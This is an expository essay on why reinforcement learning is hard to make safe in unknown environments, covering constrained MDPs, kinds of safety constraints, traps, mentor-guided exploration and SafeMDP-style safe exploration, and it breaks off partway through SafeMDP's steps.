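# Why reinforcement learning is hard to make safe in unknown environments

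## What a safety guarantee for a learning agent means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving feedback on the results. The agent acts on an environment, such as a road with traffic, a chemical plant, or a patient under treatment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward over time.

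An agent receives rewards step by step, but good decisions depend on what comes later. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore distinguishes the reward from the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. A state with a low immediate reward can have a high value if it usually leads to higher rewards later.

The agent has to estimate such values from limited experience. After each action it learns its immediate reward and the next state. Kaelbling and colleagues (1996) point out in *Reinforcement Learning* that it is not told which action would have been best in the long run. To find out how a different action turns out, it has to try it, and the safety problem starts with this exploration. A common method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise takes a random one. García and Fernández (2015),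 in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration methods ignore how risky an action is.

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent that had the complete MDP could compute a good policy before acting. In an unknown environment, part of the model is missing. Often the missing part is the transition probabilities, such as how likely a car is to skid if it brakes on a given road. It may instead be how much harm an action does, or both. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) treats a case in which even the permitted amount of harm is unknown. In a common setting called bandit feedback, the agent sees only the outcomes of the actions it chose, so without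 outside information it can learn about a dangerous action only by taking it.

### A limit beside the reward

To express safety in this framework, researchers add a second signal, the cost, which measures harm or risk at each step. An MDP with such a signal and a limit on its total is a constrained MDP, or CMDP. Write $r$ for the reward, $c$ for the cost, $\pi$ for the policy and $H$ for the number of steps in a run. The problem is then

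$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le b .$$

The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $b$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over many runs of the policy, since chance events make the runs differ. There can be several costs, each with its own limit, and many papers shrink later terms by a discount factor. For a self-driving car, the reward might be for reaching the destination quickly and the cost for accidents.

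The theory goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that it established that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that does not change over time, though the policy may have to choose partly at random. Linear programming can find this policy for a moderately sized environment with known probabilities. Work on learning was separate. García and Fernández brought that work together in 2015, when they defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it matters to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

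That definition does not specify how strict the constraint is or when it has to hold, and the wider literature does not settle these questions either. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects five different senses of "safe", including never reaching a state that people have labelled unsafe and always being able to get back to any state already visited. Two systems can therefore both be called "safe" but have very different guarantees.

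### How strict the requirement is

The CMDP formula constrains the average cost over runs. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one run of every 100 and nothing in the other 99 has an expected cost of 10. It therefore satisfies a limit of 25, even though the cost in 1% of runs is 40 times that limit. The same limit would allow this accident in one run of every 40, because 1,000 × 0.025 = 25. Averaging is sensible for electricity use or machine wear, where low-cost runs offset high-cost ones, but not for crashes, because safe trips don't reduce the harm to passengers in a crash.

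Stricter requirements constrain the distribution of costs over runs. In the table, $C$ is the total cost of one run, $C_t$ is the cost accumulated up to step $t$, and δ is the tolerated probability of failure.

| Requirement | Formula | The example policy under a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le b$ | Passes, with an average of 10 |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr(C \le b) \ge 1-\delta$ | Passes if δ is 1% or more, otherwise fails |
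| Almost-sure constraint | $\Pr(C \le b) = 1$ | Fails |
| Anytime constraint | $\Pr(C_t \le b \text{ for every } t) = 1$ | Fails |

An anytime constraint implies the almost-sure constraint, which implies both the expected-cost constraint and the chance constraint. Neither of these last two implies the other. For example, a policy that has the 1,000-cost accident in 4% of runs satisfies a chance constraint with δ at 5%, but its expected cost is 40, well over the limit. A chance constraint also restricts only the probability of exceeding the limit, so a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 26 million.

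Limiting the expected number of visits to unsafe states also limits the probability of entering one at all. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the standard inequality that this probability is never more than the expected number of visits. Keeping the expected number to 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of any visit to at most 1%. The limit on expected visits is stricter than necessary, because a single run with ten visits adds ten to the count but is only one run in which the agent was unsafe.

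*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) takes the usual view that guaranteeing perfect safety is impractical, and aims instead for a verified probability of safety at a chosen tolerance. Some applications cannot accept any probability of failure. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car's fuel. Fuel burnt is the cost, the tank's capacity is the limit, and refuelling is a negative cost. A route's total cost can be within the limit at the destination even if the car would have run out of fuel ten kilometres before the petrol station. The almost-sure and anytime forms of the guarantee differ here because costs can be negative. If costs were never negative, the running total could not fall, so a run that ended within the limit would have been within it throughout.

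McMahan and Zhu prove that the best policies under an expected-cost or chance constraint can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrarily large amount. They also show that setting a smaller limit in the averaged constraint to prevent such violations can yield a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one that respects the anytime constraint.

Some safety requirements apply to each step rather than to a total. A robot arm must never exceed its torque limit, and a car must keep a minimum distance at every moment. Wachi and colleagues show that an almost-sure limit on a total can also be expressed as a limit on each step, provided that the agent tracks how much of the total limit remains. If the limit is 25 and the total so far is 20, the next action must add no more than 5 in any outcome.

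Most of these distinctions vanish when costs are never negative and the limit is zero. An average cost of zero then requires every run to have zero cost, so the expected-cost constraint is as strict as the anytime one. Tasks in which the agent must never enter certain states are an example. The weakness of an expected-cost constraint therefore comes from combining averaging with a limit above zero.

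### When the requirement has to hold

A safety guarantee can cover the agent's behaviour during learning, the final policy, or that policy's behaviour after conditions change, and none of these guarantees implies the others.

A walking robot that trains in a simulator can fall a thousand times without harm, and only the final policy matters. A controller that learns on the real machine must also be safe while it learns. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) describes two ways this requirement limits the agent. The agent can explore less, because it must stick to actions already known to be safe. It can also make less use of what it has learned, because an action that looks rewarding may lead to an unsafe state.

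Methods differ in which of these guarantees they provide. Wachi and colleagues list 17 published methods that learn by interacting with the environment under a limit on expected total cost. They record no safety guarantee for eleven of them. Five guarantee safety once learning has converged, and only one, DOPE, also guarantees it during training. By contrast, seven of the eight methods they list with a fixed hard limit at every step guarantee safety during training. In practice, the type of safety requirement and the period the guarantee covers tend to go together, even though they are logically separate.

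Training can be safe without producing a safe policy, most clearly in offline reinforcement learning. There the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and never interacts with the environment, so training harms nobody. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains why the resulting policy can still be dangerous: the data may be biased, safety labels may be missing, and the learner may overestimate the value of risky actions that the data hardly cover.

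A guarantee for the returned policy covers only the environment in which the agent learned, with its particular probabilities. A policy guaranteed to keep a safe braking distance on dry roads may not keep one on ice. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that learned safety constraints may overfit the training environment and fail to transfer, so that the agent behaves unsafely in unfamiliar situations. Bista concludes that deployment requires monitoring and a conservative fallback policy in addition to constraints during training.

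### Why maximising reward guarantees nothing

A safety guarantee is called intrinsic here if it follows from the learning method itself, without a known model, a known safe policy or an outside safeguard. Ordinary reward maximisation offers no intrinsic guarantee of safety, and the first reason is its objective. García and Fernández illustrate this with a small example from Matthias Heger, who worked on worst-case criteria in the 1990s. One policy has an expected return of 311 and another of 310, leaving out a small later reward that both receive. In the worst outcome, the first policy gets 44 and the second still gets 310. A reward maximiser chooses the first policy, which is correct under its objective because the average return is higher by 1, even though the worst outcome is lower by 266.

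Adding a penalty for harm to the reward does not guarantee safety. Bista points out that the agent may still choose a collision if it expects to collect more reward elsewhere. If a collision carries a penalty of 100, a shortcut with a 1% chance of a collision carries an expected penalty of only 1, so the agent gains by taking it whenever the time saved is worth more than 1.

Designers often get this balance wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. For nine of these functions, they could compare a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They also calculated the crash rate at which each function scores driving and staying parked equally. Even the most cautious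 function would score driving above staying parked for a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

Making the collision penalty much larger to make the agent safer has a known side effect. An agent that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then it stops improving. Knox and colleagues reply that a sufficiently good starting policy can prevent this, as can a collision penalty that starts small and grows to its proper weight as the agent improves. Both replies are reasonable, but neither yields an intrinsic guarantee, because a good starting policy is knowledge from outside and a small early penalty means tolerating crashes while the agent learns.

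Some requirements cannot be enforced by any fixed penalty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions; from a region it can stay or return. Flipping a fair coin at every choice solves the problem exactly. Replacing the two requirements with fixed rewards for each step in the regions, alongside a reward of 1 per step at the base, does not guarantee a solution. If one region has a higher reward than the other, the agent never visits the other. If the two rewards are equal and below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity, so even if it divides its visits equally, it spends only a quarter of its time in each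 region. If they are equal and above 1, it stays in one region permanently. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the coin-flipping policy is among the best, but so are policies that never visit one of the regions.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why this is not unusual. Even with the ideal weight on each requirement, the right policy may be only one of many that maximize the combined reward, so the reward alone cannot identify it. One response is to keep adjusting the weight, or multiplier, during training.

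Even a perfectly chosen penalty would not make the learning period safe, because the agent discovers that an action is penalized by taking it. By then the harm has happened, and the penalty can at best discourage the agent from repeating the action.

When harm is written as a separate cost with a limit $b$, no amount of reward can justify exceeding $b$, but this does not by itself show which actions stay within $b$. In an unknown environment, a designer who wants a guarantee therefore faces three difficulties. First, the agent cannot tell in advance which actions are harmful, and some harmful actions lead into traps, which are states it cannot return from. Second, finding a policy that respects the limit takes more computation, and establishing that it does takes more data. Third, performance suffers. Wachi and colleagues note that requirements that hold in every run usually lower reward,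 and an agent that refuses every action it cannot yet show to be safe will also refuse many safe ones.

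## Why no agent can be safe from the first step without prior knowledge

The first of these difficulties has a proof short enough to give in full. Suppose that an agent faces one of two environments, and that they look identical before the first move. In environment A, action 1 is fatal and action 2 is harmless. In environment B it is the other way round. The agent has seen nothing that could tell it which one it is in, so it has to use the same rule in both. If that rule picks action 1 with probability $p$, the agent dies with probability $p$ in A and $1-p$ in B. These add up to 1, so

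$$\max(p,\,1-p)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The agent fails at least half the time in at least one of the two environments. Choosing by a fair coin toss makes it fail exactly half the time in both, while an agent that does not randomise is certain to fail in one of them. Having more actions can raise the worst-case failure probability. If only one of ten actions is safe and it could be any of them, that probability is at least 90%.

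A better learning algorithm or a faster computer would not help, because the agent has no data to learn from before its first move. Only outside information can help. For example, a designer who believes that 99% of such situations are of type A can have the agent choose action 2 and accept a 1% risk, but the risk is 1% only if that belief is correct.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the reward version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent's regret is the total reward by which it falls short of some reference policy. If Heaven gives 1 per step and Hell gives 0, an agent that chooses wrongly at first loses $T-1$ over $T$ steps, so in one of the two environments the expected regret is at least $(T-1)/2$. Learning theorists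 usually look for regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but here it stays near one half however long the agent runs.

If the agent also has a third action, waiting, which the designer knows to be harmless, it can avoid death by waiting forever. But if waiting produces the same observations in both environments, the agent learns nothing about which one it is in, and the same argument applies the first time it tries action 1 or 2. Waiting helps only if it reveals something that differs between the environments. For example, a parked car could detect whether other cars skid at the junction, but its designer must already know that what happens to other cars indicates what would happen to this one.

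### Traps and the assumption that there are none

A fatal action is the extreme case of a trap, but a robot stuck at the bottom of a stairwell is also trapped, even if it still works. An environment without traps is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1 under a suitable policy.

The two-environment argument is much weaker in an ergodic environment, where the agent can always get back from a bad choice. If getting back takes ten steps, the agent loses ten steps' reward and knows what to avoid next time. Much of learning theory relies on this assumption, and Plaut and colleagues list several forms of it. Some researchers assume outright that the agent can always get back, and others reset the agent to a starting state at regular intervals. Others make the assumption less obviously, by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current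 state. An agent in Hell does well by that measure because every action there is equally good.

The assumption that every mistake can be undone is reasonable for a board game or a simulator, which can be reset, but not for a car on a road. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare it with the common assumption that measurement noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms designed for bell-curve noise often do only slightly worse on real noise. An algorithm designed for reversible mistakes may fail catastrophically when a mistake is irreversible, because the assumption excludes catastrophic failure. They add that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments are well known to fall into traps where traps exist. One response is to allow only actions from which the agent can probably return, but this requires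 a model of the environment, and finding the best exploration policy of this kind is computationally hard.

### Why an agent that tries everything is eventually destroyed or incapacitated

The two-environment argument concerns a single move. Cohen and colleagues prove that a large class of agents would not learn enough to stay safe even if they were lucky enough to survive their early moves.

Their setting is very general. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and it never restarts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value $V$ of a policy is a weighted average of its future rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment ν,

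$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\Big]=0 \quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$ and $V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy from that point. In one respect this asks little. It compares the agent with what is possible from its present position, so an agent in a trap meets the standard. Low regret is harder to achieve, since it compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning.

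The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Under this assumption, no course of action brings the value close to 1 in the long run. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it cannot keep receiving it nearly all the time forever. The theorem needs this assumption because an agent that already receives almost the maximum has no reason to look for anything better.

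The main step of the proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose that a light comes on again and again, and that the agent only ever presses a certain button $n$ times while it is on. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until press number $n+1$, then pay the maximum reward forever. Everything the agent ever sees is consistent with both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes that press. In the second environment, however, pressing the button has a value of 1 every time the light comes on, while by the No Heaven assumption the agent's own value does not approach 1. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is. The same reasoning covers any computable behaviour of any fixed length in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, so an asymptotically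 optimal agent must try each of these behaviours infinitely often.

Suppose destruction remains accessible, meaning that some recurring situation always offers a course of action that destroys the agent with probability at least ε. The agent takes that course repeatedly, so its probability of surviving $n$ such trials is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is 37% after 1,000 trials and less than 1% after 5,000, and it tends to zero as $n$ grows. So with probability 1, either the agent is destroyed or destruction becomes inaccessible to it. The proof doesn't depend on what the event is, so the same holds for any event, good or bad. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time.

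They call the second outcome incapacitation because an advanced agent in the real world with no way of destroying itself must have lost most of its abilities. This label is an interpretation and does not always fit. They concede that it would be odd to call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. Similarly, if engineers fence off the only cliff, falling off it becomes inaccessible, but the agent has lost very little.

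The theorem also gives no date by which the agent will be destroyed, so it has little bearing on a machine that its owners will retire after a year. It applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment, including absurd ones in which the thousandth jump off a roof brings eternal bliss. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and by never testing this he gave up asymptotic optimality. The theorem does not apply if the designer can rule out absurd environments in advance.

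Agents can also stop exploring. AIXI is a theoretical agent that starts with a probability for every computable environment, updates these as evidence comes in, and maximises expected reward. It is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues use a simplified version with two actions to illustrate how it can stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that time never coming. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If the agent tries it at step 100 and receives nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455,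 so the agent does better to stop.

Stopping does not guarantee safety, even though it looks like sensible caution. The agent stops because another try is unlikely to bring a reward. Whether it stops before or after a fatal try depends on the probabilities it started with, which are either prior knowledge or a guess in place of it.

### How much prior knowledge is enough

In most settings nobody has worked out how much an agent must know at the start. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, by Schiffer and Janson, gives an unusually concrete answer for one of the simplest control problems. A system such as a drone hovering near a target has a position $x$, and the agent applies a control $u$. The next position is

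$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,u_t+w_t ,$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance and the agent does not know $a$ and $b$. It should stay near zero without using much control, and at every step it must keep the expected next position, $a x_t+b u_t$, between a lower limit $D_L$ and an upper limit $D_U$.

Schiffer and Janson note that with no information about $a$ and $b$, no first action is guaranteed to be safe. The one exception is at exactly zero, where their system starts and where applying no control is safe whatever $a$ and $b$ are. But the next position then equals the disturbance, so the agent learns nothing about $a$ or $b$. Once the disturbance has moved the system off zero, every possible control breaks a limit for some values of $a$ and $b$.

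They therefore assume that the agent starts with an interval containing $a$, an interval containing $b$, and a controller that it knows to be safe. When the disturbances have a maximum size $\bar w$, narrow enough intervals supply the controller. The agent takes any guess $(a,b)$ from the intervals and applies $u=-(a/b)x$, which would bring the expected position to exactly zero if the guess were right. The error in the guess leaves a remainder, and this remainder stays within the limits if the wider interval has a width of at most

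$$\frac{\min(D_U,|D_L|)}{\left(1+\bar a/\underline b\right)\left(D_{\max}+\bar w\right)} ,$$

leaving out a small term that vanishes over long runs. Here $\bar a$ is the largest possible $a$, $\underline b$ is the smallest possible $b$, and $D_{\max}$ is the size of the larger limit. Take limits of −1 and 1, with $a$ at most 1 and $b$ at least 1. If disturbances can reach 2, it is enough to know each number to within an interval of width 1/6. If they can reach 4, the interval has to shrink to 1/10. The condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Still, Schiffer and Janson argue that over long runs their assumption of a known safe controller comes close to the bare minimum, which is that safe control is possible at all and the agent knows one way of achieving it.

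Schiffer and Janson's algorithm starts with the known controller, adds small random variations, and re-estimates $a$ and $b$ as data come in. The probability that it ever breaks the constraint shrinks faster than $1/T$. When the disturbances are large enough, its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as for the problem without safety limits. This is partly because respecting the limits produces information. Under a purely proportional control, $u=-Kx$, the data determine only $a-bK$. Near a limit, the agent has to depart from this rule, which lets it estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. These results cover a single position and a single control. Schiffer and Janson expect much of this to carry over to more dimensions but leave the proof to later work.

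### Accepting a limited amount of harm

Some harms are bad but not fatal, and for these we can ask how many an agent must cause in order to learn. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that an agent without a model will cause some harm in training and prove that the amount can be finite.

Their simplest case is a row of machines, some of which cause damage with a fixed but unknown probability when used. If the designer tolerates no damage, the agent can discard a machine the first time it causes any. A machine that causes damage with probability $\mu_a$ lasts $1/\mu_a$ uses on average. Three unsafe machines with damage probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1% would together get at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 uses on average, and would cause damage at most three times. The agent never discards a safe machine, because a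 safe machine never causes damage. Regret in such problems normally grows without limit, but here it stays finite because the agent only has to sort the machines into safe and unsafe, not find the best one.

When the designer tolerates a small rate of damage, the agent risks discarding good machines, because a single accident no longer proves that a machine is over the limit. The agent runs a statistical test on each machine and discards it when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the tolerated rate is 10% and the designer wants to keep machines with a rate of 5% or less. If the agent may wrongly discard each of those with a probability of up to 5%, the bound that Castellano and colleagues prove is about 146 uses per unsafe machine. Reducing that probability to 1% raises the bound to about 224. Faster detection therefore brings a higher risk of discarding good machines, possibly including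 the best one.

They extend the zero-tolerance case to Markov decision processes, where an action may do its damage only several steps later. A pair of a state and an action counts as unsafe if no later behaviour can rule out damage. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, a smallest non-zero transition probability ρ and a maximum delay of $L$ steps, the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at most

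$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log\big(|S||A|+1\big).$$

For 100 states, 4 actions, ρ = 0.1 and a delay of 5 steps, the bound is about 144,000 samples, though Castellano and colleagues call it loose. A more serious limitation is that the proof lets the learner sample any state and action, whatever has happened before. That is possible in a simulator or on a test bench with spare parts, but not for an agent in a trap. The result therefore limits the number of harms only when the learner can survive them. It does not affect the two-environment argument, where the agent cannot recover from the first harm.

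A companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), gives the agent a fixed allowance of damage for each run. To learn how much allowance each action requires, the agent needs an approximate model of the transitions, so this approach also depends on outside knowledge.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

People rarely have to make a deadly mistake to learn that it is deadly, because someone else can tell them. Cohen and colleagues apply this idea in an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. At each step, it either takes the action that looks best according to its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. How likely it is to defer depends on how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor over the next few steps.

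Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. If its probability of handing control to the mentor stayed above some fixed value, it would eventually gain more information than that, which is impossible. The probability therefore tends to zero. By then Mentee predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately, and it would notice if its own policy were doing worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and it may do better.

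Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid containing rewards and traps, where each trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than either its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. This was a small test with a mentor that never made a fatal mistake. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory makes only the exploration safe, so Mentee can still enter a trap while doing what it wrongly estimates to be best.

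### When the agent should ask

To close that gap, the agent has to recognise when it does not know enough to act alone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The goal is for the agent to come as close as possible to the mentor's chance while asking less and less often.

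The first result is that if the agent asks questions less and less often, its chance of catastrophe tends to 1 in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and half that on average. An agent that has asked about only a few sections has to guess in the rest, so it makes nearly half a million mistakes. Each mistake is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the chance of avoiding one across all of them is only about 4 in a million.

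The positive result needs two further assumptions. Plaut and colleagues call the first local generalization: if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, borrowing the action from a situation $x'$ for use in situation $x$ changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, where $L$ is a constant. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot should call for similar treatment. This is close to the continuity assumptions that other safe exploration methods use. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. (Technically, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of actions a class of policies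 can reproduce.)

The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do, based on the mentor's answers so far and an occasional random question, which limits the number of mistakes. Before acting on a prediction, the agent also looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks the mentor if the nearest one is too far away. This limits the harm from each mistake, since a mistake at distance $\varepsilon$ from such a situation adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. At the first step there are no earlier situations, so the agent always asks. It gets past the two-environment argument because the mentor knows which action is fatal and tells it.

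Over a run of $T$ steps with situations described by $n$ numbers, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, up to constant factors. The total risk shrinks as $T$ grows, not only the average risk per step.

Avoiding catastrophe is not the same as doing the job well, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could do both in an environment with traps. The 2025 paper proves that it can, under much the same assumptions. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's shortfall in reward into two parts, one for being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and one for choosing worse actions in the states where it is. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense keeps both small. The resulting regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

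$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

which is slower than $T$, so the average loss and the rate of asking both tend to zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy in 2019, covered only environments with a finite number of states, where an agent could eventually ask about every one.

In practice the growth rate is a serious weakness. With $n=1$ and a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 questions, leaving out constants. With $n=10$ it gives about 534,000, or more than one question every two steps. The run would have to last $10^{22}$ steps for the rate to fall to one in ten. The agent needs this many questions because it learns only by asking, and the number needed to cover a space rises steeply with the space's dimension. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce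 the number of questions considerably.

The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent whose mentor enters traps may do the same. Plaut and colleagues accurately describe their agent as having no prior knowledge of the environment, but the guarantee depends on the mentor, the measure of similarity and the class of possible mentor policies, which all come from outside the learning process.

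Experiments with learned detectors have used traps that a person can undo. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) considers cases such as a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot pick it up again. The agent learns to detect and avoid such states, and calls for help if it enters one anyway. It can ask after the mistake because a person can put the object back on the table. On a set of simulated control tasks, the agent needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods.

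## Exploring outward from what is known to be safe

An agent can explore safely without a mentor if it starts somewhere its designer knows to be safe and if danger changes gradually from place to place. A rover on level ground can measure the slope where it stands, infer that the next metre is not much steeper, move there and measure again. Most methods that guarantee safety during learning start from a small safe set like this, use an assumption about regularity to judge the states around it, and extend the set step by step. The starting set and the assumption are prior knowledge, and without such knowledge no method can guarantee that the first action is safe.

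### How far one measurement reaches

The simplest such assumption is a Lipschitz bound, a number $L$ such that danger changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Suppose danger changes by at most 2 units per metre and the agent's current position is 3 units inside the limit. The agent would have to move at least 3/2 = 1.5 metres to reach the limit, so it can certify every state within 1.5 metres as safe. If its measurement could be wrong by 1 unit, it can count on a margin of only 2 units and can certify states only within 1 metre.

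The agent then moves to the edge of the certified area and measures again. Suppose danger in this direction actually rises by only 1 unit per metre, so that the limit is 3 metres away. After 1.5 metres, the agent has a margin of 1.5 units and can certify another 0.75 metres, then 0.375. Each move halves the remaining distance, so the agent needs five moves to get within 10 centimetres of the limit. With an assumed bound of 4 instead of 2, it would need twelve. Assuming too large a bound makes exploration slower but not less safe.

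If an agent assumes too small a value for $L$, the bound on how fast danger can change, it can certify unsafe places as safe. For example, an agent that starts 3 units below the limit and assumes danger rises by at most 2 units per metre will certify everything within 1.5 metres. If danger actually rises by 3 units per metre in some direction, it reaches the limit after 1 metre, and at 1.5 metres it is 4.5 units above its starting level and 1.5 units over the limit. The agent may not be able to detect this error from earlier measurements, because the steepest change between two measured points gives only a lower bound on $L$. Danger could still rise much more sharply just past the last measurement.

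*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) applies Lipschitz bounds to a harder problem, in which the agent does not know where its actions lead. If an action once took the agent from $s'$ to $s''$, a similar action from a nearby state must end near $s''$. Each past transition therefore defines a ball of possible outcomes, and the true outcome lies where the balls overlap. The agent takes an action only if it can get back to its starting set from every state in the overlap. The guarantee that it can return has no failure probability, because the method uses no statistics, but it holds only if the environment is deterministic and the Lipschitz constants are valid. Bıyık and colleagues note that an agent that learned the constants while exploring would lose the guarantee.

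One of their simulated robots jumps on hilly ground whose slope increases without limit, so no single constant is valid everywhere. They set the constant to 1.4 for the central region, which requires some knowledge of the terrain. Both test environments have only one dimension. The method has to explore the boundary of the safe set, and the boundary grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A line of 100 cells has two boundary cells, a cube with sides of 100 cells has about 59,000, and its six-dimensional equivalent has about 114 billion.

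### SafeMDP step by step

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced SafeMDP, the standard example of this approach. SafeMDP is designed for an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state $s$ has a safety value $r(s)$, which must not fall below a threshold $h$. The agent can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits. It starts in a set of safe states that it can move between freely.

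The agent estimates the safety value elsewhere with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel, which specifies how strongly the values at two states are correlated. A measurement shifts the estimate at nearby states and reduces the uncertainty there. Suppose the threshold is 0, every state starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the agent measures a value of 3 without noise. At a neighbour with correlation 0.9, the estimate becomes 2.7 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.87. The value two standard deviations below the estimate is about 0.96, which is above the threshold. At a more distant state with correlation 0.5, the same calculation gives about −2, so the agent cannot treat that state as safe.

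SafeMDP repeats five steps:

1. The agent updates the Gaussian process with its latest measurement, which gives an estimate $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state.
2. It forms the confidence interval $\mu(s)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$ and keeps only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals for that state. Call the lower end $l(s)$ and the upper end $u(s)$.
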